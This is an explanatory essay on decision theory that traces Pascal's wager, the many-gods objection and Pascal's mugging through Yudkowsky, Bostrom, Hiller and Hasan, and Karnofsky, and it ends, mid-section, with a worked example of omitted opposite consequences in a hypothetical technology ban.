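# Pascal's mugging and the neglect of opposite consequences in reasoning about catastrophic risk

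## Expected value, Pascal's wager and the many-gods objection

Pascal's mugging is a problem in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. A stranger promises an enormous benefit, or threatens an enormous harm, and asks for a small payment. The story is almost certainly false, but if the stakes are large enough, even a tiny chance that it is true outweighs the price, and anyone following the standard rule of maximizing expected value should pay. Many people find that absurd, and philosophers disagree about which step of the reasoning to reject. One common reply is that the calculation includes the enormous benefit that paying might bring but leaves out the chance that refusing might bring an equally large one.

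Both the problem and this reply come from Pascal's wager, a seventeenth-century argument for religious belief, and from one of the earliest objections to it. Hájek and Jackson point out in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* that arguments with the same structure now appear in debates about nuclear policy, global warming and research on artificial intelligence.

### Expected value

A *prospect* is an option together with its possible outcomes and the probability of each. *Utility* is a number for how much a person values an outcome. The *expected value* of a prospect is the sum of the values of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Many philosophers call this sum "expected utility". Hájek and Jackson give the example of a bet on a fair coin that pays $10 on heads and costs $1 on tails. Its expected value is (0.5 × $10) + (0.5 × −$1) = $4.50. Declining is worth $0, so someone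 who cares only about the money should take the bet.

Fire insurance is a more serious example. Suppose a family can insure a $300,000 house for $400 a year, and the chance of a fire destroying it is one in a thousand each year. Going uninsured has an expected cost of $300 a year, which is less than the premium. But utility is not proportional to money. Franklin gives the usual reason in *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory*: $100 matters far more to a poor person than to a rich one, and a family that has just lost its house is poor. Suppose an uninsured fire would be 1,500 times as bad for this family as paying the premium. If the premium counts as a loss of 1 unit, going uninsured has an expected value of 0.001 × −1,500 = −1.5, compared with a certain −1 for buying the policy. The family should therefore buy it, even though it will get nothing back in 999 years out of 1,000.

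So a small probability is not by itself a reason to ignore an outcome, but how small it is still matters. If the chance of fire were one in two thousand, the expected value of going uninsured would be −0.75, and the policy would no longer be worth its price.

### The wager

Blaise Pascal, a French mathematician and religious writer, left the wager in unfinished notes that editors published after his death. He starts from the claim that "Reason can decide nothing here" (*Thoughts*, 1910 translation) and asks which way to bet on God's existence, without offering a proof of it. By betting on God he meant keeping up a way of life, with masses and holy water, that might bring an unbeliever to faith. Nobody can abstain, because carrying on as before is also a bet.

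The general idea is older than Pascal. Franklin finds a version of it in the Christian writer Arnobius, around 300, and another in a 1638 book by William Chillingworth, who compared religion to risking a penny on a small hope of a hundred thousand pounds. Pascal contributed a rule for weighing the prize against the chance of winning it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* derives the modern formula for the fair price of a gamble, the probability of winning times the prize, from his wording.

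The main entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, sets out the argument with three premises:

1. The possible outcomes have the values in the table below, where f₁, f₂ and f₃ are finite numbers. Betting on God, if God exists, brings an infinite reward.
2. A rational person gives God's existence some probability greater than zero.
3. A rational person does whatever has the highest expected value, when one option does.

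| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

If p is the probability that God exists, and f₁, f₂ and f₃ are finite payoffs, the expected value of wagering for God is (p × ∞) + ((1 − p) × f₁), which is infinite. The expected value of wagering against God is (p × f₂) + ((1 − p) × f₃), which is finite. Pascal therefore concludes that one should wager for God.

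In the insurance case, halving the probability halved the expected loss and reversed the decision. Here halving p changes nothing, because half of infinity is still infinity, and so is a trillionth of it. By this reasoning, a devout Catholic and someone who gives Catholicism a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true should make the same choice. Only a few people escape this conclusion, such as strict atheists, who put p at exactly zero, and people whose p is infinitesimal, meaning above zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Many philosophers regard setting p at zero as dogmatic, because it rules out ever changing one's mind. Pascal seems to have anticipated the infinitesimal case, because he limits the argument to "a finite number of chances of loss".

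The infinite reward also puts the wager outside classical decision theory, which includes a continuity axiom. Hájek and Jackson explain the conflict with an imaginary dial that sets the chance of winning salvation instead of $0. Under the axiom, some setting of the dial must be exactly as good as a sure $1. No setting is, because any chance above zero of an infinite prize is better than the dollar, and a zero chance is worth nothing.

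### Every act ties

The wager looks powerful because its conclusion doesn't depend on the size of the probability, but that also defeats it. Developing a point made by Richard Jeffrey and Antony Duff, Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, considers someone who tosses a fair coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. The expected value is half of infinity plus half of something finite, so it is infinite. Wagering for God only if a die lands on six, or only if a lottery ticket wins, has the same infinite expected value. Decision theorists call such plans mixed strategies.

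Hájek also argues that whatever people do, there is some chance they will end up believing. Someone who ignores the question and goes for a beer might find faith later, and so might a devil-worshipper. Any positive chance times infinity is infinity, so every act has the same expected value. Under premise 3, people should choose the best option when there is one. Here no option is best, so the conclusion would not follow even if all three premises were true.

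Someone who rejects Pascal's premises but still gives them a one-in-a-billion chance of being correct faces the same tie between all acts, because a billionth of infinity is also infinite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this result "Pascal's Revenge".

Monton (2011), in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager*, defends the wager against someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to wager for God. If the coin lands tails, Monton observes, the person has the same reason to toss again, and will sooner or later throw heads. Robertson answered that the chances might shrink with each round. Someone who rolls a 4-sided die, then a 9-sided one, then a 16-sided one, and so on, has only a one-in-two chance of ever rolling the number that commits them to God.

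George Schlesinger proposed a simpler repair, which is to choose, among options with infinite expected value, the one most likely to deliver the infinite prize. Wagering outright then beats the coin, and the coin beats the beer. Hájek finds the rule plausible at first sight but objects that it appears nowhere in Pascal. That is a fair objection to reading the rule into Pascal, but someone deciding what to do has no reason to refuse a sensible extra premise. Hájek's deeper complaint is theological. Pascal held that adding to infinity makes it no larger, which suits a reward that nothing could better. Hájek argues that if the value of salvation shrinks when multiplied by a half, something else could exceed it. Liz Jackson and Andrew Rogers would accept that consequence, because they are more confident that a 0.9 chance of an infinite good beats a 0.1 chance than that salvation is the best thing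 possible. This seems right, at least for anyone interested in the decision rather than in Pascal's doctrine.

### Other gods

The many-gods objection is harder to answer. Pascal's table has a single column for "God does not exist", but that column includes every world in which some other god exists and has different rules about whom to reward. Denis Diderot wrote in 1746 that "An Imam could reason just as well this way". James Cargile later showed that it is easy to come up with more alternatives, since for every real number one can imagine a god who prefers contemplating that number to any other activity.

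Diderot's version of the many-gods objection weakens Pascal's wager less than people often suppose. In *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, Duncan considers a table with one god who saves only Christians and another who saves only Muslims. Christianity and Islam both have infinite expected value and unbelief does not, so the wager gives no reason to prefer either religion but still counts against having none. Adding a god who saves everybody gives unbelief infinite expected value too, though a defender of the wager can reply that a believer is saved in more of the possible worlds.

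The unbeliever's case needs a god who saves *only* unbelievers. Duncan mentions that Jeff Jordan, a defender of the wager, traces this figure to Leslie Stephen in 1898. A harsher relative, in the notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, is Michael Martin's "perverse master", who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't. With the god who saves only unbelievers in the table, it becomes symmetrical:

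| | God who saves only Christians | God who saves only Muslims | God who saves only unbelievers | No god |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christianity | ∞ | finite | finite | finite |
| Islam | finite | ∞ | finite | finite |
| Unbelief | finite | finite | ∞ | finite |

Unbelievers only have to accept that this third god has a nonzero probability of existing, which is all Pascal asked them to accept about his God.

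Duncan distinguishes an "ambitious" version of the objection from a modest one. On the ambitious version, any non-zero probability for the unbelievers' god gives all three rows infinite expected value, so they tie and the wager gives no reason to prefer belief. Duncan argues convincingly that this fails. Suppose an urn holds a million marbles, all black except for one white one. One lottery ticket wins if someone draws a black marble, and another wins if someone draws the white one. For a prize of a million dollars, anyone would choose the first ticket, and it would be very odd to become indifferent just because the prize was infinite. The theory therefore needs a repair that ranks the tickets, such as Schlesinger's rule. But any such repair will also rank the gods, which breaks the tie.

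Duncan's own repair is to replace ∞ with H, a finite number as large as anyone likes. Let p꜀ be the probability of the god who saves only Christians and pₛ that of the god who saves only unbelievers. Christianity then has a higher expected value than unbelief exactly when

p꜀ − pₛ > a / H,

where a is the worldly advantage of unbelief, weighted by the probabilities. Since H is enormous, the right-hand side is practically zero, and the whole decision comes down to which of the two gods is more probable. If p꜀ is 0.00002 and pₛ is 0.00001, Christianity wins by a colossal margin. Swap the numbers and it loses by one. Pascal's followers can still say that p꜀ may be tiny. They can no longer say that probabilities don't matter, because a minute difference between two of them now settles everything.

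The modest version of the objection is therefore that the wager does not favor belief, because nobody has grounds to judge that p꜀ is the larger.

### Are some gods more probable than others?

Defenders of the wager argue that we can dismiss gods invented as counterexamples to it. Jordan argues that invented gods lack the backing of a living tradition, so generations of inquirers have never had the chance to test them. William Lycan and Schlesinger appeal to simplicity. They argue that a perfect being is a simpler hypothesis than a god who favours a particular kind of worshipper, and that scientists prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the data equally well. Franklin goes furthest and gives invented gods a probability of zero. He argues that people who make real decisions consider only possibilities they have some reason to believe in. The risk committee of a nuclear power plant, for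 example, does not decide that no precaution is worth taking because endless other catastrophes are conceivable.

The appeal to tradition is a weak argument for the people it is meant to persuade. Pasternack (2012) defends the wager in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, but he points out that tradition also vetted and kept many claims that science later overturned. He prefers to exclude gods by the structure of the decision table, which requires a fixed outcome for choosing each god. That requirement excludes, for example, a trickster god who rewards and punishes on a whim, but it does not exclude a god who consistently saves only unbelievers.

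Franklin's position is more plausible, since people ignore bare possibilities all the time and would be paralysed otherwise. But he allows that an invented god could acquire some probability if someone gave a halfway reasonable argument for it, and Duncan offers one. If, as the wager assumes, the evidence for God is insufficient, Duncan thinks it slightly less preposterous that a morally perfect being would save those who didn't believe because the evidence was lacking than that it would withhold the evidence and save only those who believed anyway. Both policies seem immoral to him, so he gives each god a probability of a small fraction of one per cent. Scripture favours the Christian god and moral considerations favour the other, and he doubts that human judgement is precise enough to tell which is more probable.

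Some philosophers have tried to answer the many-gods objection. Paul Bartha treats the wager as a series of decisions, after each of which a person raises the probability of whichever god looked like the better bet. He shows that some probability assignments favourable to Pascal are stable under this process. Oppy (2018), in *Infinity in Pascal's Wager*, replies that there is no good reason to require stability and that Bartha left out gods who deserve at least as much consideration. *Pascal, Pascalberg, and friends* (2020) argues that some people are entitled to ignore every religion but one, and acknowledges that the wager can then support Judaism for one person, Christianity for another and Islam for a third.

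The view that Pascal's audience had just two options faces a difficulty even in the Paris of 1660. Franklin concedes that Pascal did not state the two options fairly. The Jesuits, whom Pascal had attacked in print, held that good works might be enough for salvation, so on their view wagering against God could also bring an infinite reward.

The modest objection therefore seems to succeed against Pascal's own version of the wager, but it depends on a judgement about evidence and could fail if the evidence changed. Being unable to say which god is more probable is different from knowing that they are equally probable. A reader who thinks that scripture outweighs Duncan's moral argument, even slightly, again has a decisive reason to believe.

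Much of the trouble so far comes from infinity, but the reward can be finite, as Chillingworth's hundred thousand pounds was. Half of a very large finite prize is worth less than the whole, so tossing a coin no longer ties with wagering outright, and the continuity axiom holds. Opposite possibilities can still be raised, and *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan 2023) uses them in a "many muggers" reply. But probabilities matter again, as they did for the family with the house. This leaves open whether the reasoning is now safe, or whether a finite prize can be so large that a negligible chance of it still decides what to do.

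## How Pascal's mugging works

### Yudkowsky's threat

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, argued that a finite stake can dominate a decision much as an infinite one does. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), he imagines a stranger who asks for five dollars. The stranger claims that our world is a computer simulation and that, unless he gets the money, he will use magic powers from outside it to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people.

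The carets stand for the arrows in a notation that the computer scientist Donald Knuth devised for very large numbers. One arrow means ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Each extra arrow repeats the operation before it:

- 3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987
- 3^^^3 = 3^^(3^^3), which is a tower of exponents containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes
- 3^^^^3 = 3^^^(3^^^3)

Writing out even the three-arrow number in ordinary digits would take far more material than the known universe contains, and the four-arrow number is vastly larger.

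Yet a very short computer program could calculate either number, given unlimited time and memory. Yudkowsky assigns probabilities using Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor that bases each hypothesis's starting probability on the length of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the probability, so a hypothesis that takes 20 bits to state starts at about one in a million. Adding another arrow takes only a few bits, so it makes the hypothesis slightly less probable while multiplying the number of deaths by more than anyone could write down.

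Describing the magic powers takes many more bits, because a full description would have to include the outer universe, its laws and the stranger's connection to our world. The starting probability is therefore much lower than the short English phrase suggests. Yudkowsky replies that it is still nowhere near low enough to offset 3^^^^3. Even if the probability were a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has letters and then a 1, multiplying it by 3^^^^3 would still give 3^^^^3 for all practical purposes.

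Yudkowsky did not think people should pay, and said he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than hand over the money. His worry was about an AI that worked out all these probabilities and acted on the result, with no instinct to laugh the stranger off. The stranger isn't even necessary. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, points out that any action at all has some tiny chance of affecting 3^^4 people, and a tinier chance of affecting 3^^5. If the numbers grow faster than the probabilities shrink, each new possibility adds more to the expected value than the last one did, and the sum never settles on a total. (Peter de Blanc has proved a related theorem.)

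### Bostrom's offer

The philosopher Nick Bostrom replaced the threat with a promise and used numbers small enough to check by hand. In Bostrom (2009), *Pascal's mugging*, a mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to talk Pascal out of his wallet, which holds 10 livres. The mugger offers to come back the next day with double the money, then raises the offer to ten times as much. Pascal gives him a one-in-a-thousand chance of keeping his word, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the money. Pascal still refuses, because he thinks a stranger is much less likely to bring him 20,000 livres than 100.

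The mugger then says that he has magical powers and can give Pascal any finite amount of happiness. He asks how likely it is that he has these powers and will use them to keep any promise he makes, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him, so a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would make the deal exactly fair. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion:

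(1 / 10 quadrillion) × 1,000 quadrillion − 1 = 100 − 1 = 99 happy days.

Pascal sees no flaw in the arithmetic. He mentions that he has begun to have doubts about infinite values, but the mugger assures him that the deal involves none, and Pascal hands over his wallet.

The argument needs four premises:

1. Value has no upper limit. For Bostrom's Pascal, 2,000 happy days are twice as good as 1,000.
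2. The probability that the mugger will keep his promise is greater than zero.
3. As the promise grows, its probability falls more slowly than the promise grows, so that the product of the two has no upper limit.
4. A rational person maximizes expected value.

If m is the number of days promised, p(m) the probability of receiving them and c the price, Pascal should pay whenever m × p(m) > c. Premise 3 guarantees that the mugger can find a large enough m. Pascal unknowingly accepts this premise when he gives the same probability to every promise the mugger might make. He also says that he rejects risk aversion and doesn't value later days less than earlier ones, but the mugger remarks that his argument doesn't strictly need these assumptions. If Pascal were cautious, the mugger would only have to promise more, as long as value has no upper limit.

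Some philosophers reject premise 1 and hold that value has an upper limit, while others reject premise 4 and ignore very small probabilities. Both changes also affect many decisions unrelated to muggers. It would be simpler if the mugger's promise were too improbable to matter even without these changes.

### Muggings and ordinary long shots

Premise 3 also distinguishes a mugging from everyday decisions about unlikely events. A family insuring its house against a one-in-a-thousand fire can lose only what the house is worth to it, and the probability can be estimated from fire records. An insurance salesman therefore can't make the policy a better deal by claiming that more is at stake.

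Voting works the same way with a smaller probability. Suppose one vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding a national election, and the better candidate would do the equivalent of $1,000 of good for each of 100 million people. The expected benefit of voting is then $100 billion ÷ 10 million = $10,000. The chance is tiny only because each voter has a small share in a large effort, and the votes together will decide the election. In Bostrom's story, the mugger's promised reward is itself extremely improbable, and it would remain so even if a million people handed over their wallets.

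In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky complains that people now use "Pascal's mugging" for any appeal with very high stakes, whether or not the probability is low, and says this makes him regret inventing the term. He had in mind appeals from charities that try to prevent human extinction. High stakes do not make a probability small, and he thinks people alive today should expect to find reasonable chances of affecting a very large future. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry, *Pascal's mugging*, compares the case for such causes to the case for voting.

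By Yudkowsky's standard, the payoff in Bostrom's example is too small for a real Pascal's mugging. The mugger promises 10¹⁸ days, and Yudkowsky would readily put the chance that a random stranger has magic powers below one in 10¹⁸. He thinks numbers around 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, cause no problem either. The problem starts with numbers like a googolplex, which is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros, because only numbers built by repeated exponentiation grow faster than the probability shrinks.

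He is right about the label, but whether a particular charity has a reasonable chance of success is an empirical question. Neither comparing it to voting nor calling it a mugging answers that question.

### A pint of beer and a physics budget

Two later writers bring the problem closer to real decisions. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. The stranger says that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity. He says the brewery also develops vaccines and needs another £2 to keep the electricity on and finish the one that would work. The descendant thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the plague is real and, if it is, a one-in-a-million chance that buying the pint would stop it, which gives a combined chance of one in a quadrillion.

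The stakes come from published research. The Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, and a billion people living on it at any one time would add up to about 10 quadrillion lives. A one-in-a-quadrillion chance of saving them is worth ten lives. Pascal objects that humanity has a 99 per cent chance of dying out early anyway. That cuts the figure to a tenth of a life, or about 2,000 days (Balfour's mugger mistakenly says 200), and Pascal buys the pint.

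This stranger can't keep raising the stakes, because the Earth will stay habitable for only so long. If Pascal had given the story a one-in-a-quintillion chance instead, the pint would have been worth about two days of life, and he had no particular reason to prefer the higher probability. So the pint is a weaker mugging than Bostrom's, although its stakes are more believable.

The stranger's parting argument is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on his word. Suppose Pascal is choosing between two shops, and the road to one passes an important diplomatic building. Driving that way slightly raises the chance of crashing into an envoy who is about to conclude a treaty that would reduce the risk of nuclear war. Pascal answers that the other shop's bright orange packaging might put some future leader in a rash mood. The stranger replies that the two stories need not be equally likely.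 With 10 quadrillion lives at stake, even a tiny difference in probability matters more than the groceries. Anyone who maximizes expected value would apparently have to think about human extinction before every errand.

In April 2026 the physicist Adrian Kent raised the same problem about research funding in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*. He starts from the hypothesis that humans have perhaps 30 years left to direct fundamental physics before AI takes over. If so, the discoveries most likely to matter after that are those that change how AI develops. A theory that goes beyond quantum mechanics, for example, might allow much more powerful computers. Kent would prefer humans to find such a theory while they are still designing AI systems, rather than leave it to AI systems that design themselves.

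Kent gives a 10 per cent chance that nature allows measurements which quantum theory rules out, and a 1 per cent chance that these will make computers much more powerful in the medium term. He argues that even if his figures were a thousand times too high, the expected impact would justify the research, unless worries about Pascal's mugging mean that the expected impact should be scaled down very substantially.

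He has reason to take such products seriously. Around 2000, physicists were discussing whether a particle collider might produce "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that could set off a runaway reaction and destroy the Earth. One proposed upper limit on the probability was 2 in 100,000. Kent pointed out that this limit still allowed for about 100,000 expected deaths among people then alive, and something like 10¹³ if future lives count.

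But Kent doesn't think a large product should settle the matter by itself. He wants a lower bound on the probability, an upper bound on the impact, and a survey of other hypotheses that score as high or higher. These requirements are sensible because the two bounds stop anyone from inflating the stakes without adjusting the probability, and the survey keeps a hypothesis from being favored just because somebody thought of it.

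Kent's proposal doesn't yet meet them. A 1 per cent chance is far larger than the probabilities in a Pascal's mugging, but it covers only whether the physics exists and proves useful. A funder also needs to know how likely more money is to lead humans to the discovery first, and how likely that is to make the future better. Kent raises the second question but doesn't estimate the probability. For now, the argument supports looking into such questions, which is roughly what he asks for.

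### Does the probability fall fast enough?

When Bostrom's mugger offered 20,000 livres, Pascal answered that larger promises are less credible. Peter Baumann thinks Pascal should have said the same about promises of happy days. His *Counting on numbers* (2009) describes a game in which two players each name a number and the higher number wins. Few people would play it if they had to go first. Bostrom's Pascal in effect goes first, because he names a probability before hearing the promise.

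According to Baumann, Pascal's probability p(m) that the mugger will keep his word depends on the promise m. If the wallet is worth 1 and m × p(m) stays below 1 for every promise, then Pascal should refuse every offer, and premise 3 is false. Baumann also notes that Bostrom's mugger never objects to this reasoning when the promise is in livres.

*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a 2010 post on the forum LessWrong, objects that promises of happy days differ from promises of money. A stranger needs more money to keep a bigger promise of money, but magic that could deliver a thousand happy days could presumably deliver a million. Pascal's doubts are about the magic, so they need not grow with the number of days promised.

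This seems partly right. A larger promise deserves some extra suspicion, because a liar loses nothing by promising more. But Baumann's argument works only if a promise a million times larger is at least a million times less likely to come true, and probability theory doesn't require that. Someone can consistently think the mugger is as likely to deliver a million days if he promises a million as he is to deliver a thousand if he promises a thousand.

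Hiller and Hasan continue Bostrom's dialogue to find out whether a falling probability would save Pascal. This time he refuses to name a figure in advance. Instead he gives the mugger a formula for the chance of receiving x days of bliss if the mugger promises them:

p(x) = 1 / (1,000,000 × (x + 1,000)).

A promise of one day has about a one-in-a-billion chance of being kept, and the chance keeps falling as the number of days promised rises. The expected gain from a promise of x days is x × p(x), which is always less than a millionth of a day, so no promise is worth the wallet.

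The mugger has not yet said what he will promise, so Pascal also has to guess. He gives a promise of x days a probability of 1/2ˣ, and the total expected gain is still minute. Then the mugger introduces his Boss. If he was going to promise x days, the Boss will arrange for 2ˣ other people to silently promise the same, each as likely to deliver as he is. The 2ˣ promises cancel the 1/2ˣ, and each possible value of x now adds

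x / (1,000,000 × (x + 1,000))

to the expected gain. As x grows, this approaches one millionth of a day and stays there. Adding up infinitely many such terms gives an infinite total. Pascal protests that the story about the Boss is crazy and gives it one chance in 1,000 quadrillion, but an infinite total divided by 1,000 quadrillion is still infinite.

Pascal's mugging resembles the St Petersburg game, a coin-tossing gamble with an infinite expected value, but Hiller and Hasan consider the mugging a deeper problem. Unlike the game, it doesn't require a coin or a bank that looks able to pay. People could even imagine that the next person they meet is silently making them the offer.

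Pascal then replaces x with 2ˣ in his formula, so that the probability falls exponentially and the total becomes tiny again. The mugger asks why he didn't use this formula in the first place, and Pascal admits that he chose it only because it lets him keep his wallet. The new formula would also fail if the Boss recruited 4ˣ people instead of 2ˣ, because the total would be infinite again.

Hiller and Hasan conclude that Pascal has four options, all bad. He can give every promise at least a fixed minimum probability, and lose his wallet to anyone who promises enough. He can let the probability fall in proportion to the size of the promise, and lose it to the Boss. He can change the formula whenever someone makes a new offer, which is ad hoc. Or he can refuse to assign probabilities at all, but then he needs to explain why he assigns them to anything else.

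The argument against a falling probability is slightly weaker than it looks. Pascal gives the Boss's story one fixed probability, no matter how many accomplices it involves, so he is again committing to a probability before the payoff is set. Baumann could insist that a story with more accomplices, and therefore more total bliss, is less likely to be true, but he would need a reason independent of wanting to keep the wallet.

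### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson proposed in an October 2007 comment on Yudkowsky's original post that harm to many people has "a low correlation with what any random person claims to be able to effect", as quoted in the encyclopedia article *Pascal's mugging*.

*Pascal's Muggle* turns the suggestion into a numerical argument. If a great many people exist, very few of them can be in a position to decide what happens to all the others. Suppose at most ten people can share responsibility for any one event, and other people's choices settle a given person's fate at most ten times. Then a randomly chosen person has at most a 100-in-N chance of holding the fate of N people. Multiplying that chance by N gives at most 100 expected lives at stake, whatever number the mugger names. Yudkowsky calls this reduction in probability a leverage penalty.

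Hanson's argument also gives Pascal the reason he was missing. It concerns power over other people, while Bostrom's mugger offers happiness to Pascal himself. But Yudkowsky notes that the argument works for any network of causes and effects, so it should cover days of life as well. The Boss's scheme offers x × 2ˣ days in all. If the chance of being able to gain N days is at most 1/N, each possible promise adds at most 1/2ˣ of a day, and together they add at most one day, even with more accomplices.

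Yudkowsky applies this penalty in addition to the one for complexity. If the chance of saving 3^^^3 people were exactly 1 in 3^^^3, giving the mugger five dollars would save one life on average, which is a bargain. The mugger could equally have said 3^^^3 + 1, or any larger number, so there are endlessly many such offers. With both penalties, their expected values have a finite sum.

His main objection is that the leverage penalty is too strong for any evidence to overcome. Suppose someone refuses the mugger's offer to save a googolplex people, and the sky then splits open to show the mugger at the controls of the simulation. If they had started with a one-in-a-googolplex probability that his claim was true, they would need around a googol bits of evidence to change their mind. The eyes send the brain roughly a megabit a second, so a lifetime of watching miracles would not be enough. Yudkowsky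 calls this person a "Pascal's Muggle", after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books.

The objection applies to science too. In another of his examples, a physicist discovers simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. The equations also imply that our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people, whose existence would depend on whether we destroy ourselves first. The penalty rules out anyone being in a position to affect so many people, so a colleague who applies it has to reject the equations however well they fit.

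This is a serious problem. Whether some equations describe dark energy shouldn't depend on how many people could someday make use of it.

Yudkowsky partly defends the penalty by arguing that it causes no problems at the scale of the universe we can see. Suppose the future could contain 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that its fate depends on the roughly 100 billion humans who have ever lived. Under the penalty, anyone's starting chance of being one of those humans is about 1 in 10⁶⁸. Overcoming those odds takes about 226 bits of evidence, and looking around a room provides far more than that.

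When the stakes are as large as 3^^^3 lives, someone who sees the sky open can react sensibly without believing the mugger. If the sight is a billion times more likely when his story is true than when it is false, the probability that it is true rises from 1 in 3^^^3 to a billion in 3^^^3. That is still practically zero, but multiplied by 3^^^3 lives it gives a billion expected lives, so the person pays. The decision depends on the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the promise. Yudkowsky finds this less stupid than ignoring a hole in the sky, but he is uneasy about someone paying while almost certain that it will do no good.

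Yudkowsky says he would change his mind properly, because his original probability must have been a mistake. The mugger can exploit this as well. If seeing the sky open would convince him, then consistency seems to require that he already give the story more than a 1-in-3^^^3 chance, and so he should pay now. Yudkowsky refuses and accepts that he is being inconsistent. He argues that nobody has the computing power to work out everything their beliefs imply, and that only real evidence, not a description of it, should make him go back and check.

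That reasonably describes how a sensible person behaves, but a rule is a poor solution if its user must override it in exactly the cases it was designed for. Yudkowsky knew of no better solution and called the problem "wide-open".

### Adjusting unreliable estimates

In *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell criticizes donors who choose between charities using only an explicit expected-value formula. Many of the inputs are guesses, so a very high result may reflect the guesses more than the charity. When he reposted the article on LessWrong, he also proposed it as a "solution" to Pascal's mugging.

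His remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what one would have expected before seeing it, and to give the estimate less weight the less reliable it is. Suppose that charities do 1 unit of good per dollar on average, and that their results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If someone estimates a charity's value at E, with a typical error of s, the standard formula for the adjusted value is

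(s² + E) / (s² + 1).

| Estimate (E) | Typical error (s) | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.001 |

The careful estimate of 3 keeps most of its value, while the wild estimate of 1,000 loses nearly all of it and ends up below the equally unreliable estimate of 10. So if the error grows along with the claim, a mugger makes his offer less attractive by promising more.

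This is good advice for choosing between charities, and it doesn't penalize claims just for being large. An estimate of 1,000 backed by strong evidence would be reduced only slightly. *My notes on why we can't take expected value estimates*, a reader's summary from 2022, describes Karnofsky's conclusion as a general defence of resisting arguments that seem intuitively wrong and have little evidence behind them.

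Most of the protection against a real mugging, though, comes from the bell curve. Its probabilities fall far faster than the values grow, so anyone who adopts it has already rejected premise 3. It also strengthens Yudkowsky's objection. A bell curve gives a result a googolplex times better than average a probability much lower than one in a googolplex, so the person under the burning sky would be even harder to convince. With a prior that falls more slowly, evidence could change that person's mind, but the mugging might also succeed.

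Hiller and Hasan's own solution is to ask what else might happen to Pascal if he keeps his wallet. It doesn't require the mugger's promise to be less probable than Pascal thought.

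## The objection that an analysis omits the opposite consequences

Hiller and Hasan object that the mugger's list of outcomes leaves out any enormous, improbable benefit of refusing and any enormous harm that might come from paying.

An analysis is *one-sided* when it includes a large improbable consequence that favours one option but omits comparable consequences that favour the alternative. Someone who raises this objection can accept the rest of the mugger's reasoning, including the idea that a one-in-10-quadrillion chance is worth counting. They object that, to be consistent, a calculation that includes such a small chance of the mugger's reward should also include equally small chances of the opposite result.

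This objection differs from saying that the probability is too low to bother with. A person who ignores everything less likely than one in a billion also has no reason to pay the mugger, but that is because they ignore the consequences on both sides without comparing them.

### A ban with a catastrophe on each side

Suppose a government is considering a ban on a new technology. The ban would certainly cause 1,000 deaths, perhaps because the technology has medical uses. It also has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe that would kill 10 billion people. That chance saves an expected 10 billion ÷ 1 million = 10,000 lives, so the ban seems to save 9,000 on balance.

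Then someone points out that the ban could itself lead to 10 billion deaths, for instance by keeping the technology from people who would have used it to stop a pandemic. The result now depends on how likely that is:

| Chance that the ban causes 10 billion deaths | Expected deaths caused | Net lives saved by the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9,000 |
| 0.5 in a million | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.9 in a million | 9,000 | 0 |
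| 0.95 in a million | 9,500 | −500 |
| 1 in a million | 10,000 | −1,000 |
| 2 in a million | 20,000 | −11,000 |

Let p be the chance that the ban prevents the catastrophe, q the chance that it causes one, N the number of deaths in either case and c the certain cost. The ban is worth having when

p − q > c / N.

Here c / N is 1,000 ÷ 10 billion, or 0.1 in a million. The ban example has the same form as Duncan's comparison of two gods, but it requires the difference in probability to reach a definite size, whereas practically any difference was enough in Duncan's.

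So critics can't defeat the ban just by describing how it might cause a catastrophe. They have to argue that it is at least nine-tenths as likely to cause one as to prevent one. The requirement gets stricter as the stakes rise. If 10 trillion lives depended on the ban, because it also affected future generations, q would have to be at least 99.99 per cent of p.

The omitted catastrophe can be a different size from the one the ban might prevent. A one-in-100,000 chance of causing a billion deaths also amounts to 10,000 expected deaths. But critics must not count the same deaths twice. If the ban blocks a technology that would have stopped a pandemic, they can count the pandemic deaths as a harm of the ban or count preventing them as a benefit of having no ban, but not both.

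### Equal, larger or unexamined

The charge of one-sidedness can mean that the omitted consequences are as large as those included in the calculation, that they are larger, or only that nobody has examined them. Critics can easily shift from one claim to another, though each supports a different conclusion.

If the omitted consequences are equal in expectation to the opposite ones the analysis counts, the enormous stakes cancel out and only the ordinary losses matter. The ban loses 1,000 lives and the mugger's victim loses a wallet, with no expected benefit in either case. This fully answers a Pascal-style argument, but it requires a positive reason to think that the opposing consequences are equal.

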